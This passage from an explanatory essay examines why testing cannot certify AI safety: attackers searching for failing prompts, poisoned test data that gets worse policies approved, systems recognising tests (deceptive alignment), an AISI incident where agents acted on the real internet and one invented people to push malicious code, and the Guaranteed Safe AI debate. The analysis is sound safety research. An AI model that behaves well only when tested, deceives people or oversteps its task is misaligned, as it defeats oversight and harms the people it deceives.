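People can also misjudge a response, because whether advice causes harm may depend on facts they don't know, such as the user's medical history. Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish requirements on a system's outputs from requirements on the outcomes, and point out that checking outcomes takes a model of the world as well as a record of what the system wrote.

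### Attackers who choose the inputs

A failure probability is an average over inputs, but an attacker can look for the inputs that fail. If a model responds harmfully to 0.1% of test prompts, someone who tries 1,000 similar prompts has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works. If the model responds the same way each time, the attacker can reuse and share that prompt, and the failure probability for anyone who uses it is close to 100%.

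Long testing can still miss failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, but Dalrymple and colleagues note that users got around its safety precautions within a day.

Attackers can also interfere with what a controller observes. In the experiments in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022), policies that were safe without noise became unsafe when an attacker altered their observations. One attack increased safety violations but left the reward high, so an operator who watched only the reward would not have noticed. Training against attacks made the policies much safer. One policy trained this way withstood all five attacks tested, but this doesn't show that it would withstand others.

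The margins for a shift of limited distance apply if a designer can limit how far an attacker can alter each observation. It may be realistic to assume that an attacker can change a sensor reading by at most 2 cm, but it is hard to imagine a comparable limit on how users word their prompts.

### False records in the test data

An attacker may also corrupt the test itself, though this takes some effort in an ordinary test. A robot that fails on 3% of trips will fail about nine times in 299, and the attacker has to remove all of those failures for the robot to pass.

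Tests that use an older policy's data are more fragile, because they give some runs far more weight than others. For the delivery robot with 20 junctions, the largest weight was about 127,000, so one invented success among 1,000 runs could add 127 to the estimated probability of success, even though a probability can't exceed 1.

Ozisik and Thomas (2020), in *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, studied this attack. Their attacker knows both policies and the safety test, and adds k invented runs to n real ones. The most damaging invented run repeats the action with the highest likelihood ratio at every step and reports the best possible result. If performance lies between 0 and 1 and the largest weight is w, these runs raise a lower bound based on Hoeffding's inequality by at most

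w × [k/(n + k) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) − √(ln(1/δ)/(2(n + k)))].

The first term in the brackets is the fraction of the data that is invented. The other two terms reflect the larger sample, which makes the bound look more precise than it is. Dividing by the sum of the weights removes the factor w, but the increase can still be slightly more than 1, which is enough to make the worst possible policy look perfect.

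Ozisik and Thomas tested the attack with 1,500 real runs in a small grid world and in a diabetes simulator. In both, the new policy was worse than the old one. One invented run was enough to get the worse policy approved when the test divided by the sum of the weights. The ordinary weighted test needed 49, or 3.2% of the enlarged dataset. They warn against concluding that the ordinary test is more secure, since the other test needed fewer invented runs partly because its estimates were more accurate to begin with. They also point out that false data can arise without malice, and an incorrectly configured insulin pump could produce 49 false records in a morning.

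The algorithm Panacea defends against this attack by capping the weights. The user states the maximum number of false runs the data may contain and how large an error is acceptable, and the algorithm calculates the cap. In the diabetes simulator, Panacea's strictest setting raised the number of false runs the attacker needed from one to 65. But a lower cap also makes good policies look worse, so the algorithm keeps the old policy more often. The maximum number of false runs is also difficult to know, because a false run can look just like a real but rare event.

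In its meta-review of the paper, NeurIPS (2020) suggested that casual readers needed a further warning that a mathematical guarantee does not replace the safety requirements of a particular field. A diabetes treatment, for example, would still need medical oversight.

### Systems that recognise a test

Trials predict failures in operation only if the system behaves the same way in both. Suppose a delivery robot trained on a test track has learned to slow down near yellow floor tape, and the streets have none. It could complete any number of trips on the track without a failure, and those trips would put no upper bound on its failure rate on the streets.

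The robot does not intend to mislead anyone, but a more capable system might recognise a test from subtler signs and behave well in order to pass. Researchers call this possibility deceptive alignment. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses the broader term "evaluation awareness" for when a system detects that it is being evaluated.

The larger the share of tests a system recognises, the less the results show about its behaviour in operation. Suppose a system recognises 90% of tests and never fails in those, but fails with probability p whenever it sees no sign of a test, including in operation. Each trial then fails with probability 0.1p. After 299 trials without a failure, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that 0.1p is at most 1%, so p may be as high as 10%. If the system recognises every test, the trials put no limit on p, and running more of the same kind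 won't help.

The tester usually doesn't know what share of tests the system recognises as tests. One solution is to use trials that the system can't distinguish from real work. A random sample of real work would qualify, but then any failure does real damage.

Recognition can also make a system look worse than it is, because an agent that believes its targets are fictional may do things to them that it would not do to real people.

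### Ten runs out of 122

This question came up in July 2026, when the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven language models as autonomous agents on a cybersecurity challenge, using one of two simulated networks for each run. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned actions on the real internet in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

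The exact 95% interval for that probability would be 4.0% to 14.6% if the runs were independent and equally likely to go wrong. But the models differed. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. This table shows the counts implied by that split.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
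| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 10.0% to 36.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 0.1% to 14.9% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% to 8.0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 4.0% to 14.6% |

The runs were not independent, so these intervals are too narrow. One agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. If the runs had come in groups of five, with every run in a group giving the same result, the whole test would be equivalent to about 24 independent runs with two failures, and the interval would be 1.0% to 27.0%. AISI also stopped the evaluation once it noticed the problem, so the number of runs may have depended on the results.

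The bound also depends on what counts as a failure. If only real-world harm counts, there were no failures in 122 runs, and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 2.4%. But AISI says that several cases came close to harm and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance, so the absence of harm is partly evidence about the people the agents tried to deceive.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could solve the challenge only by going beyond its task, but agents misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions too. AISI can't say to what extent the agents believed they were in a fictional scenario.

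The interval therefore applies only to this mix of models, on these challenges, with these settings. It doesn't cover the public versions of the models, which have their classifiers on, or everyday work such as drafting a report. It also isn't an upper limit for other uses, since an agent with a longer task or wider access might misbehave more often. The closest real deployments are probably inside AI companies and security teams, where agents may have open internet access and fewer filters. The test is strong evidence that such behaviour can occur in those deployments, but it gives little indication of how often.

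### The dispute over guarantees for general AI

Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that testing alone can't justify high confidence in powerful AI systems. Their proposal, Guaranteed Safe AI, has three components. A world model predicts the effects of the system's actions, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification in the model, or proves an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't. They compare this with civil engineering, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

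Critics object that the proof is about the model, not the world. Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that engineers have known of such practical limits for decades. He gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander, whose builders could guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed but not that the craft would land safely. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says the proposal only moves the problem, because someone has to show the world model is accurate. He would rather developers spent the time studying specific threats. He also considers even a small language model far too large for existing verification tools.

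Proponents agree that a proof depends on its model, but *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that the model must be sound and need not be exact. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. A monitor can also compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a backup controller when they disagree. The paper adds that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that Guaranteed Safe AI at least makes them explicit.

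Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that if the model may be wrong with a small probability at each step, the guarantee weakens as the run gets longer, just as it does with a per-step risk limit. Someone has to establish that probability, and Hatfield-Dodds is right that if the evidence comes from data, the limits on what trials can certify return. Moving the problem to the world model may still be worthwhile, because developers can test the model before they let a dangerous system act, and they can reuse it for many systems. Accurate predictions won't be enough, however, because errors in observation, memory, planning or feedback can also lead to unsafe decisions, as Yu (2026) warns in the survey *Towards Safe World Models*.

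Soundness is easier to achieve for some systems than for others. An engineer can write down limits on wind and sensor error for an aircraft controller, but the users of a general assistant can do almost anything with its answers, and a verifier whose model allows for all of those uses might approve almost no answers. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably would itself show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This is only partly convincing, because such a system has to predict whatever affects its plan's success, but a guarantee must also cover side effects that the system doesn't need to predict for its plan to succeed.

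The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding work on the proposal with £59 million. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA has dropped a planned second round of projects on AI for physical systems with quantitative guarantees. Ammann (2026) writes in the programme's thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that £18 million meant for training specialised AI has gone to tools for modelling and proof. She also writes that timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind a verified "gatekeeper" has become less likely.

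ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, not to a fault in the method, and its first round of projects continues. But the approach has lost one of its main planned demonstrations. The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity and verified software, where the gap between model and reality is smaller because the thing being verified is itself a formal object. Hatfield-Dodds also broadly supports using AI to write verified software, so the two sides are closest here, but he doubts that it can replace other safety work on general systems.

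### Risk ratings in words

The AI company Anthropic uses phrases such as "very low" to rate the risk of catastrophe in its risk reports. METR reviewed the report on sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", although it found several of the supporting claims weak. METR's confidence rested partly on the model having been in public use for weeks without a major incident, which by Littlewood and Strigini's reasoning provides little evidence about rare catastrophes.

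METR was more critical of a second report. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the catastrophic risk from AI-automated research was very low.

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". These ratings don't specify an ε or a δ, so outsiders can't work out how many incidents would contradict them. A precise number might not be better, because an estimate for an event that has never happened would rest mostly on judgment and could suggest more evidence than there is.

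According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August report also disclosed that Anthropic had left these filters off for contractors for eleven months. A certificate for the model with its filters on would not have applied to any of the contractors' conversations in that period, whatever the choice of ε and δ.
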